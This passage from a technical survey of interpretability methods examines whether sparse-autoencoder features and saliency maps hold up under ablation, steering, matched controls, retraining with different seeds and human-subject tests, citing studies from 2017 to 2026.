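4. Compare the probability of each next token with its probability in the normal run.

Suppose x is (3, 1), d is (0.6, 0.8) and z is 2. Ablation subtracts zd from x, which gives (1.8, −0.6). If a later layer computes the score for some token as x₁ + 2x₂, ablation lowers that score from 5 to 0.6.

Subtracting the feature from x leaves in place the part of x that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Some researchers instead replace x with the dictionary's reconstruction, minus the feature. The reconstruction error then also affects the output, so a fair comparison is with a run that uses the full reconstruction.

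Steering uses the same steps but adds a multiple of d, or sets the feature to a fixed strength. Bricken and colleagues gave their one-layer model the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue with more numbers. When they held the Arabic-script feature at its highest observed strength, the model wrote Arabic script instead.

A list of activating examples shows only that the feature and Arabic script occur together. Ablation compares the same text with and without the feature, so nothing about the text can explain the difference. Steering adds the feature to text unrelated to Arabic to test whether the feature is enough to produce the effect. Both tests are also independent of the SAE's training, which does not use later layers. If a feature active on Arabic also makes Arabic characters more likely, the training objective did not directly produce that match.

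### Early tests and matched controls

Both studies that brought SAEs to language models in 2023 included interventions. Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature active on apostrophes, and the token whose score fell most was "s", which often follows an apostrophe.

They also tried to change a specific answer. Their model, Pythia-410M, completed sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". They ran a second version with Vanessa in place of Bob, and copied feature strengths from that run into the original one:

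x′ = x + Σⱼ (z̄ⱼ − zⱼ)dⱼ

Here z̄ⱼ is the strength of feature j in the Vanessa sentence, and the sum covers only the features they chose to copy. They added features one at a time, each time choosing the one that brought the predictions closest to those for the Vanessa sentence. They needed fewer features and smaller changes to the activations to get equally close than they did with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. But the sparsest dictionaries couldn't get as close, even with every feature copied, because they rebuilt the activations less accurately.

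These experiments show that dictionary features can affect the output in sensible ways, but not how unusual that is. Removing any active feature disturbs the network somewhat, and Korznikov and colleagues found that a partly random dictionary could edit facts about as well as a trained one.

Several studies from 2026 therefore compare the chosen features with matched ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) selected features that seemed to help a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. On one task, ablating nine of them together lowered accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while ablating random sets of nine with similar strength and frequency left it at 93.6 per cent on average. Ablating the chosen features hurt performance more than ablating the random sets in all 12 combinations of task and dictionary design.

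*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined single-token features, which dictionaries also find in networks with random weights. In the trained model Gemma-2-2B, ablating these features damaged the prediction more than ablating other features of similar strength at the same positions. This was also true for the most weakly active quarter of the single-token features. Finding a feature for the token "tasks" is therefore weak evidence about what a network has learned, but a trained network may still rely on that feature.

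The damage from an ablation also has to be specific to the intended output. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures this in a toy model whose true features are known, by dividing the change in the intended output by the average change in all the others. A ratio near 1 means that the ablation did only general damage. According to the paper, even a direction that matches a true feature exactly is not enough, because the encoder may fail to activate it when that feature is present.

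### How many names survive ablation?

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) combined these precautions. It trained TopK dictionaries on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, with 32 features active per token. The dictionaries captured 93 to 99 per cent of the variance.

The study named each feature after a token that tends to come next when the feature is active. The measure is enrichment:

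enrichment = P(token comes next | feature active) / P(token comes next)

If "York" follows 1 in 5,000 tokens overall but 1 in 50 of the tokens that activate a feature, its enrichment is 100. A name was acceptable if its enrichment was above 4.

The study ran this check on four null features in each of the four layers: a random direction, a real feature's direction with its entries shuffled, a noisy copy of the unshuffled direction, and a feature that was almost never active. All 16 failed the check. This was an easy test, as the study acknowledges, because none of the 16 scored above 1.2, while the real features used to make the noisy copies scored 137 to 187.

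The study then took the 150 most enriched features from each layer and ablated them on text it had not used for naming. If a feature named after "York" really helps to predict "York", removing it should hurt that prediction more than others. With ΔL for the increase in prediction error, the test statistic is

S = (ΔL on the named token − ΔL elsewhere) / standard error of this difference

The study counted a name as supported if S was above 1.96 and the prediction of the named token got worse. For each feature, it tested up to three control features on the original feature's token. The controls came from the same dictionary and had similar strength and frequency but different names.

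Of the 600 features, 191 had names that occurred too rarely in the test text. More than half of these had the same name, the "send" in "Townsend", which was common in a single article. Another 4 had no suitable control. Ablation supported the names of 45 per cent of the remaining 405, compared with 0.5 per cent for the controls.

| Layer | Features tested | Names supported | Controls supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
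| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 24% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 54% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 42% | 2% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 58% | 0% |

The test was slightly stricter for the controls, since a feature's controls counted as passing only if most of them passed. With only one control per feature, the controls' pass rate is 2 per cent, which is about what chance would give. The gap is large either way. A token that often follows a feature's activity is a real clue to what the feature does, and other features that are equally active do not have the same effect.

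Still, more than half of the names lacked support, even though the tested features were those with the strongest associations. Some of the names may be wrong, or the test may have missed real effects. To estimate how much the test misses, the study ablated directions taken from the gradient of the named token's score, which should affect that score by construction. In the smaller model, the test detected 90 per cent of them. If it detected the effects of real features equally well, the 40 per cent of names it supported in that model would imply a true share of about 44 per cent. But a direction chosen for its effect is easier to detect than a feature that contributes a little, so the true share could be higher. In the larger model, the check often failed. At layer 8, 93 per cent of the gradient directions affected other predictions more than the intended one, so the test's sensitivity there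 is unknown.

Adding each feature where it was normally inactive gave more favourable results, supporting 65 per cent of the names, and 70 per cent passed at least one of the two tests. The study had no matched controls for adding features, so some of these successes may come from disturbing the network in general rather than from the specific feature added.

The researchers published their plan before the first run with controls but changed several parts of the method after seeing the results. The original method gave 46 per cent for the features and 7 per cent for the controls, so the main finding does not depend on the changes.

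### Why activity is a poor guide to effect

A feature that follows some behaviour closely can still have little effect on it, for reasons that Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, set out mathematically. Suppose two units always have the same activation on ordinary text. One network computes its output from the first unit, and another from the second:

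F₁(x) = x₁

F₂(x) = x₂

Both networks give the same output on all ordinary text, so any statistic computed from their activations and outputs on that text, such as a correlation, is also the same. But raising x₁ alone by 1 raises the first network's output by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an intervention moves the activations in a direction along which they never vary on ordinary inputs, data from those inputs cannot determine the size of the effect, or even its sign, without further assumptions about the network.

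The network's weights supply the missing information. To a first approximation, the effect of changing the activations by Δ is

Δ · ∇F

where ∇F is the gradient of the output with respect to the activations. For ablation, Δ is −zd. The calculation resembles gradient times input, with activations in place of pixels.

Guo and colleagues compared this gradient estimate with a linear prediction from each feature's activity, using GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B. When ablating a feature had any effect, the gradient estimate had the right sign in 91 to 97 per cent of cases and the activity-based prediction in 17 to 35 per cent. The activity-based prediction used only the last token of the prompt. Many features were active only on earlier tokens, so it predicted no effect for them, which counted as wrong. Its scores therefore cannot be compared directly with the 50 per cent expected from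 guessing the sign.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical measure of importance selected 39 features for the task. Ablating the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how common such mismatches are.

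The gradient shares a limit with saliency maps, because it gives the slope only at the current activations. It predicted the effects of small amounts of steering almost perfectly and remained useful for steering up to a feature's highest observed strength. At five times that strength, the error was more than half the size of the prediction for most features.

### Recognizing a word and producing it

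People who want to steer a model usually search for features whose examples fit the concept. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that many of these features are poor choices. They took 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and multiplied each feature's direction by the model's output weights to find the 20 tokens it most directly promotes. They then computed two scores for each feature. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much steering with the feature raises the probability of a token on the list after the neutral opening "In my experience,".

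Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the last third tended to show the reverse. Few features scored high on both.

A layer-8 feature for "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering did not make the model write "primary", and strong steering made it repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature seems to pass the identity of the current input word to later layers. A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. With the right amount of steering, the model continued "She saw" with a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

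The scores show that the words that activate a feature are often not the words it makes the model write. A feature with a low input score can still have a clear pattern. The apostrophe feature is active on apostrophes and promotes "s", so its input score could be low even though both its activity and its effect are easy to describe.

Arad and colleagues used the output score to select features for steering. Discarding features that scored below 0.01 removed about 60 per cent of them and raised the number of relevant words in the steered text by about two thirds or more. Discarding the same number at random did not help. The word count used the same 20-token lists as the output score, which favours the method, so a separate benchmark in which a language model judged the text is better evidence. On that benchmark, the strictest filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from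 0.387 to 0.470 at another, which are factors of 1.9 and 1.2 over their own unfiltered run. The abstract reports a two- to threefold improvement because it compares the filtered scores with the benchmark's older published ones. The filter only removes features, so it doesn't help when the only feature for a concept is a poor one.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly found, with several steering methods and tasks, that picking the features whose activity is most strongly associated with a behaviour did not give the best steering.

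### The right answer by an unused route

Steering a feature may change the model's output through a mechanism that ordinary text never activates. Suppose a feature's strength, z, never exceeds 5 on real text, and a later unit that promotes Arabic characters computes ReLU(z − 8). The unit is always off on real text. Steering the feature to 15 turns the unit on and the model writes Arabic, but this is no evidence that the feature promotes Arabic at its normal strength.

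Interventions often push activations outside their normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple example in which all normal activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre, even though each coordinate is normal on its own. They found such shifts with several common methods, even when they only replaced activations with an SAE's reconstruction. They also mention experiments that multiply feature strengths by up to 15.

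A shift is harmless if later layers ignore it. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested whether researchers can recognize harmful shifts. The experimenters added hidden routes to four language models. Each route stayed off on every test prompt but could turn on during an intervention. They could then switch off the routes and check whether a successful intervention still worked. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, subject-verb agreement and choosing between "he" and "she". The interventions swapped activations between prompts or moved them along chosen directions, and did not use dictionary features.

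The distance between altered and normal activations was not a reliable sign of a false success. On the pronoun task, successes that depended on a hidden route were usually closer to normal than genuine ones. Checking the later layers was more reliable. Liu and Chen forced each later unit back into the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the effect disappeared. This identified false successes well when the hidden route pushed single units out of range, but often failed when every unit stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal.

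Searching for an effective direction made the problem worse. When directions were trained to change the pronoun in models with the more visible kind of hidden route, 81 to 100 per cent of the successes ran mostly through those routes. Someone who tries thousands of features and keeps the one that steers best could run into the same problem, because that is also a search for an effect.

It is less clear how common such routes are in unaltered models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on single units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did on the agreement task when the search excluded the directions most likely to be genuine. These figures leave out any routes that the check doesn't detect.

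Smaller interventions are less likely to produce unusual activations. Ablation removes only as much of a feature as was present, though what remains can still be an unusual combination. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) presents a method that steers activations along the curved surface where they normally lie, whereas ordinary steering moves them in a straight line and off that surface.

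### Features that cover for each other

Interventions can also miss features that matter. Suppose a network predicts an Arabic character if either of two features is active. When both are active, removing one doesn't change the prediction, so an experimenter who tests them separately would conclude that the network uses neither. Removing pixels has the same weakness when an image contains the same information in two places.

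Dictionaries often contain groups of features that respond to similar inputs. Bricken and colleagues found at least four features for Arabic and related scripts. On the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", their main feature was inactive and another was active instead. Later layers can also compensate for a missing part of the network, which researchers call self-repair.

This may explain some of the unsupported names in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*. Ablation failed to support 222 of the 405 features, but 100 of these passed when the study added the feature where it was normally inactive. That result would fit other features having compensated for the ablated one, but the addition test had no controls, so other explanations are possible.

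Ablating several features at once can show what they do together, as it did with the nine features for learning from examples. But it doesn't show what each one contributes, and there are too many groups to test. Even a dictionary of 4,096 features has more than 8 million pairs, so researchers have to guess which features belong together, usually from the examples that activate them.

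## Would a second run give the same explanation?

A dictionary feature can pass an ablation test and still be missing from a second dictionary trained on the same network. A useful check is to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the explanation stays the same, because this doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. For saliency maps, researchers changed how the images were encoded or altered single images slightly. For dictionaries, changing the random initialization is enough.

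### Maps that change when the prediction does not

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared two networks that do exactly the same thing. They trained the first on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and built a second network that cancels the shift in its first layer. If m is the shift and b₁ the old bias of a first-layer unit, the new bias is b₂ = b₁ − w·m, so that

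w·(x + m) + b₂ = w·x + b₁

From there on, the two networks have the same activations, outputs and gradients, so the plain gradient gave identical maps for both. So did guided backpropagation, which had failed the randomization test. The maps from gradient times input changed. For example, if the gradient is 3 at both a black pixel and a white one, their attributions in the first encoding are 0 and 3, so the map marks the white pixel. In the second encoding they are −3 and 0, so the map marks the black pixel.

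Integrated gradients gave the same maps for both encodings when the baseline was an all-black image, but different maps when it was a list of zeros, which means black in the first encoding and white in the second. When Kindermans and colleagues used a checkerboard pattern as the shift, the checkerboard appeared in the maps even with a baseline set to the darkest pixel value. Shifting the baseline along with the images would have prevented this, because the shift m cancels when the baseline x′ is subtracted from the image x: (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′. The problem therefore comes from the choice of baseline, and readers can learn little from a map without knowing its baseline. A checkerboard is easy to notice in the explanation of a digit, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that a similar artifact would be much harder to spot in an explanation for audio.

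Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the network fixed and altered each of 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs by amounts too small to see. Random noise of 8 brightness levels per pixel didn't change the predicted class, but of the 1,000 pixels that a saliency map had ranked highest, fewer than 300 on average were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. This was true of the gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, although the overall shape of the maps changed little. Deliberately chosen alterations could move the whole map, as in a photograph of a trailer truck where it moved to a cloud above the truck.

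A function of two pixels shows how this can happen:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂)

The output is 1.01 at both (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01), but the gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. Both maps are correct, because the output depends on a different pixel in each case. Ghorbani and colleagues say the same about their own results, that the maps are correct and the network itself is fragile. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) describes clearer saliency maps in networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which fits this reading. For an ordinary network, one map is evidence about one exact image and may not hold for a nearly identical one.

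### Dictionaries that differ only in the seed

When someone trains a dictionary twice on the same activations, the network can't be the source of any difference between the results. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained TopK dictionaries with 32,768 features on a layer of Pythia-160M. The runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights.

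Comparing two dictionaries takes some care because their features come in no particular order. Feature 12 in one may correspond to feature 30,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose used the following procedure:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every encoder direction in the first dictionary and every encoder direction in the second.
2. Use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity.
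3. Do the same with the decoder directions.
4. Count a feature as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7.

A similarity threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees, so features can match without being exact copies. Even so, the two dictionaries shared only 42 per cent of their features. With nine runs, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent of the features were shared.

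Features without a counterpart had descriptions with lower auto-interpretability scores on average, but some scored very well. One feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to small groups of letters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second dictionary might never have learned of the citation feature.

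Earlier studies had found more agreement between runs. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the seed, and Paulo and Belrose mention earlier findings of more than 90 per cent overlap for GPT-2. Those dictionaries were smaller and used a ReLU with a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with sparsity penalties than with TopK, and less overlap as dictionaries grew. In the version of their paper published in 2026, they suggest that TopK produces less overlap because it jumps when one feature displaces another, which may leave training with more places to get stuck.

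Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2. They compared only decoder directions and found that, on average, a feature of one dictionary had a match in about 75 per cent of the others. That is well above the figures of Paulo and Belrose, but the test was easier because the encoder did not also have to match. The table compares dictionary designs on the same layer.

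| Design | Active features per token | Explained variance | Features found in at least 95% of other runs | Features found in at most 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Longer training helps only up to a point. After 10 billion tokens, about 8 per cent of the features in the main TopK setting were still unstable, meaning they recurred in at most 5 per cent of runs.

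The unstable features matter less to the network's output. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing them from the reconstruction did much less damage, both to the reconstruction and to the network's predictions, than removing stable features. This was true even though they removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower frequency. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface patterns, and the word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable features.

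Stability also distinguished a trained network from a random one, which the average auto-interpretability score had failed to do for large models. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but the descriptions could still score highly. A few extra runs can therefore provide useful evidence about whether a dictionary reflects anything the network learned.

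### Two perfect dictionaries for the same inputs

Bad luck in training is one possible cause of these differences, but the data may also permit more than one good answer. Take a network that represents colours and shapes as four directions of length 1, all at right angles: red, blue, square and circle. There are four inputs, and each is the sum of one colour and one shape:

red + square, red + circle, blue + square, blue + circle

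One dictionary could have a feature for each colour and each shape. Another could have a feature for each combination, such as a red-square feature with the direction (red + square)/√2.

| Dictionary | Active features on a red square | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red, blue, square, circle | red and square, each at strength 1 | 0 | 2λ |
| Red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle | red square, at strength √2 | 0 | 1.41λ |

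The reconstruction error can't decide between them, because both rebuild every input perfectly. The sparsity penalty favours the second. An ordinary encoder can compute it, too. Writing x_red and x_square for the amounts of each in the input, the strength of the "red square" feature is

√2 · ReLU(x_red + x_square − 1)

which is √2 for a red square and 0 for the other three inputs.

Yet the second dictionary has no feature for red. If a later layer reads only the colour, a user searching the dictionary for what that layer reads will find two features, each tied to a shape that doesn't affect the layer. An input with a colour but no shape would distinguish the two dictionaries, since no mixture of the four combinations can rebuild plain red. If the data never include such an input, nothing in training favours the first dictionary.

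Mathematicians have worked out when a sparse dictionary is unique, and *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts one such theorem to SAEs. Its two main conditions are that no two different selections of at most k features can add up to the same vector, whatever their strengths, and that the data cover enough selections. When the conditions hold, any two dictionaries that rebuild the data perfectly with k features per input must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their features.

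The dictionary of combinations breaks the first condition for k = 2, because a red square plus a blue circle equals a red circle plus a blue square. But no input in the example contains two objects, so training would never bring this to light. The second condition is hard to meet in practice. For a dictionary of d features, the theorem uses a set of

k · C(d, k)²

examples, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. With 32,768 features and 32 active at a time, that is more than 10²¹⁹. Far fewer might be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee it. It also assumes perfect reconstruction, which no dictionary of a real language model achieves.

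### Features that split and recombine

Two colours and two shapes give four features whether a dictionary lists them separately or in combination. Ten of each give 20 separate features but 100 combinations, so only a larger dictionary has room for all the combinations. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give an example of this kind in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* and look for the effect in real dictionaries. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature in it breaks down into others.

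"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares eight dictionaries trained on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features. The comparison uses a technique called stitching, which moves features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the next smaller one, including a feature that was active on the phrase "make sure". Adding features like these usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information that they captured.

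Adding the other features usually made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller dictionary already covered the same information, which was then counted twice. These features worked only when they replaced features in the smaller dictionary. Some were narrower versions of a single feature in that dictionary, which is ordinary feature splitting. Others resembled several of its features, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

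To take such features apart, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. This meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four to rebuild each direction. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

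That test was somewhat lenient, because the model had based its descriptions of the parts partly on descriptions of the features it later had to recognize. The meta-SAE also explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. But its parts closely resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, which is better evidence that larger dictionaries combine what smaller ones keep separate. No size was clearly right, and Leask and colleagues advise trying several for the task at hand.

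### Good scores with different features

The usual scores detect little of this. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (October 2026) asked in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* how much data an SAE needs. They trained four SAE designs on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each dictionary with one trained on 500 million. Even with 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the 500-million-token dictionary. Sparse probing scores stayed broadly level. Auto-interpretability scores rose or fell with no consistent trend, and scores on the test of removing knowledge from the model varied the most.

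The features themselves were another matter. The table uses the matching rule of Paulo and Belrose and shows results for Gemma-2-2B.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK features shared with the full dictionary | ReLU features shared with the full dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The small dictionaries were somewhat related to the full one. With 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings already gave the same partner for 67 per cent of the BatchTopK features, but most of those partners pointed in rather different directions from the features they were matched with. In one moderately similar pair of ReLU features, the description of the small dictionary's feature was about medical topics, while that of the full dictionary's feature was about mathematical expressions and code.

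These percentages may even overestimate what an independent run would find. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely if the dictionaries had started from different random weights, so they probably shared a seed. Comparisons between dictionaries in Gemma Scope have the same problem. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in that collection started from the same seed.

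### One true list, or one useful description?

Some researchers hoped that SAEs would list all of a network's features, so that they could check that the network has none for, say, lying. A list that changes with the seed can't support such a check, because the run may have missed the feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of the features the network truly uses.

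Dictionaries still have many uses despite this conclusion. Once somebody has published a dictionary, its features are fixed, and anyone can test whether steering with one of them works, regardless of what another seed would have produced. But another dictionary may contradict claims about the network itself, such as a count of its features or a report that it represents a concept as a single unit.

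Song and colleagues think the pessimism has gone too far. They report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on a language model and want researchers to measure consistency routinely. Their figure is the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, so well under 80 per cent of the features could still be shared. If 70 per cent of the features had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.45, the average would be 0.80, even though nearly a third of the features had no good match. Their stronger argument is the practical one that if every new dictionary has new features, people have to name and check them all over again.

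Part of the disagreement may be about what should count as the same. Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual unstable features don't recur from run to run, but the region of the activation space they lie in stays much the same. In a plane, for example, one run might choose the directions north and east, and another northeast and southeast. If the angles between the two runs' directions were slightly wider, no direction would recur at the 0.7 level, yet both pairs would still describe the same plane. Dictionaries behaved this way on artificial data in which some true features were confined to a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

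### What it costs to make dictionaries agree

The simplest remedy is to choose a more stable design. The ReLU dictionary in the comparison above had almost no unstable features, but it explained only 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for a TopK dictionary of similar sparsity. Smaller dictionaries are also more consistent between runs, but they miss more.

Researchers can also train several dictionaries and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, selected the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. Its explained variance and its scores on a standard set of benchmarks were close to those of an ordinary dictionary. The extra runs take computing time, and the selection tends to discard rare features because they are less likely to recur. During the brief training,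 some of the selected features drifted towards less repeatable directions, which suggests that such directions help with reconstruction.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights when training TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M. The portion of surviving features shared across three seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent, but around 90 per cent of the features collapsed and did nothing. In one setting, only 1,699 of 16,384 survived, so the number of shared features grew much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600.

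Steering with the surviving features succeeded in 13.0 per cent of attempts, compared with 6.3 per cent without the penalty. The 13.0 per cent figure excludes 115 of the 300 sampled features, for which the language model gave no valid description. If they all counted as failures, the rate would be 8.0 per cent. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having fewer features, and that an ordinary dictionary of about 1,500 features might do nearly as well, but they did not test one.

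Other methods train several dictionaries side by side and push them towards the same features. Song and colleagues object that this reduces the disagreement without fixing its cause. It also makes agreement between the dictionaries less informative, because they influenced each other during training.

Agreement between independent runs does not make a feature correct either. In the example of colours and shapes, the sparsity penalty favours "red square" over "red" whatever the seed, so every successful run could learn the same four combinations. Selecting the features that recur would keep all four and still give the user no feature for red.

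## Do the explanations help people, or beat simpler tools?

People who use an explanation for a task should do it better with the explanation than without it or with a simpler tool. They may not mind if a second training run would have given a different explanation. Researchers tested saliency maps this way with human participants, but they have mostly tested feature dictionaries on benchmarks that compare them with older statistical methods.

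### Predicting what a network will do

People who understand a network should be able to predict its behaviour. Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, tested whether people could do this for a network that answers questions about photographs. In one task, participants saw a photograph and a question and predicted whether the network would answer correctly. In the other, they guessed which of its 1,000 possible answers it would give. The network had quirks that people could learn. For instance, when asked for the colour of the grass in a picture without grass, it tended to name one of the picture's main colours.

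Each participant saw a single question with 100 photographs, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. Feedback after each practice guess raised accuracy on the test from 63 to 76 per cent in the first task and from 21 to 51 per cent in the second. Some participants also got an explanation, which was either the network's confidence in its top five answers, a map of the image regions and words the network weighted most heavily, or a Grad-CAM map. None of these explanations improved accuracy significantly further, and some groups did worse. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there.

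Only 14 people per task saw each explanation, so a small benefit could have been missed, but groups of this size or smaller were enough to show the effect of feedback. The network's output also contained more information than people got from the explanations. A separate small neural network trained on the output probabilities correctly predicted success 81 per cent of the time, though it learned from about 81,000 examples, while people had 50. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018) used the same two tasks and also found no benefit from explanations.

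Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a small benefit from saliency maps. They asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a classifier would detect a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs. For each one, participants could study 12 similar photographs and the classifier's results on them. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for those 12, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. Participants with maps were right 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for those without (p = 0.045). This gain of 5.6 points is about as small as the 7-point gain from optimized images when people predicted the effect of covering part of a photograph.

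Neither group did well. The classifier reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, four times wrongly, so a participant who always predicted "yes" would have been right 71 per cent of the time, although participants couldn't have known that. They had the most trouble predicting the classifier's mistakes. Across both groups, participants were right 47 per cent of the time when it reported an animal that wasn't there and 37 per cent of the time when it missed one. They expected the classifier to be correct in 67 per cent of cases, but it was correct in 43 per cent.

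The maps did change what people noticed. Among participants who saw maps, 84 per cent of the features they thought the classifier was sensitive to were things a map can mark, such as ears or legs. Without maps, the figure was 55 per cent, and participants mentioned background and colour more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may draw attention away from properties such as contrast and lighting, which can affect the output but don't belong to particular pixels.

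### Finding faults that someone planted

Many users want to learn from an explanation whether a network has a fault. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) built faults into networks on purpose, so they knew what a good explanation should reveal. They trained one network to tell birds from dogs on pictures in which every bird had a sky behind it and every dog a bamboo forest. The network then told sky from bamboo 97 per cent of the time in pictures with no animal, so it had learned the backgrounds.

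Saliency maps did mark the background. They were little help with another fault, wrong labels on 10 per cent of the training pictures. The maps for those pictures looked much the same as maps from a network trained with the right labels, with an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99. This makes sense because a map can show that the dog's pixels mattered without showing that the network had learned to call this dog a bird.

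In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and saliency maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median ratings.

| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
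| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the classifier with wrong labels most firmly, but mainly because of its predictions, which they could have judged without a map. The maps mattered more to their judgment of the classifier that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that these maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the classifier. When the maps came from integrated gradients, participants gave this classifier the same median rating as the one with no fault.

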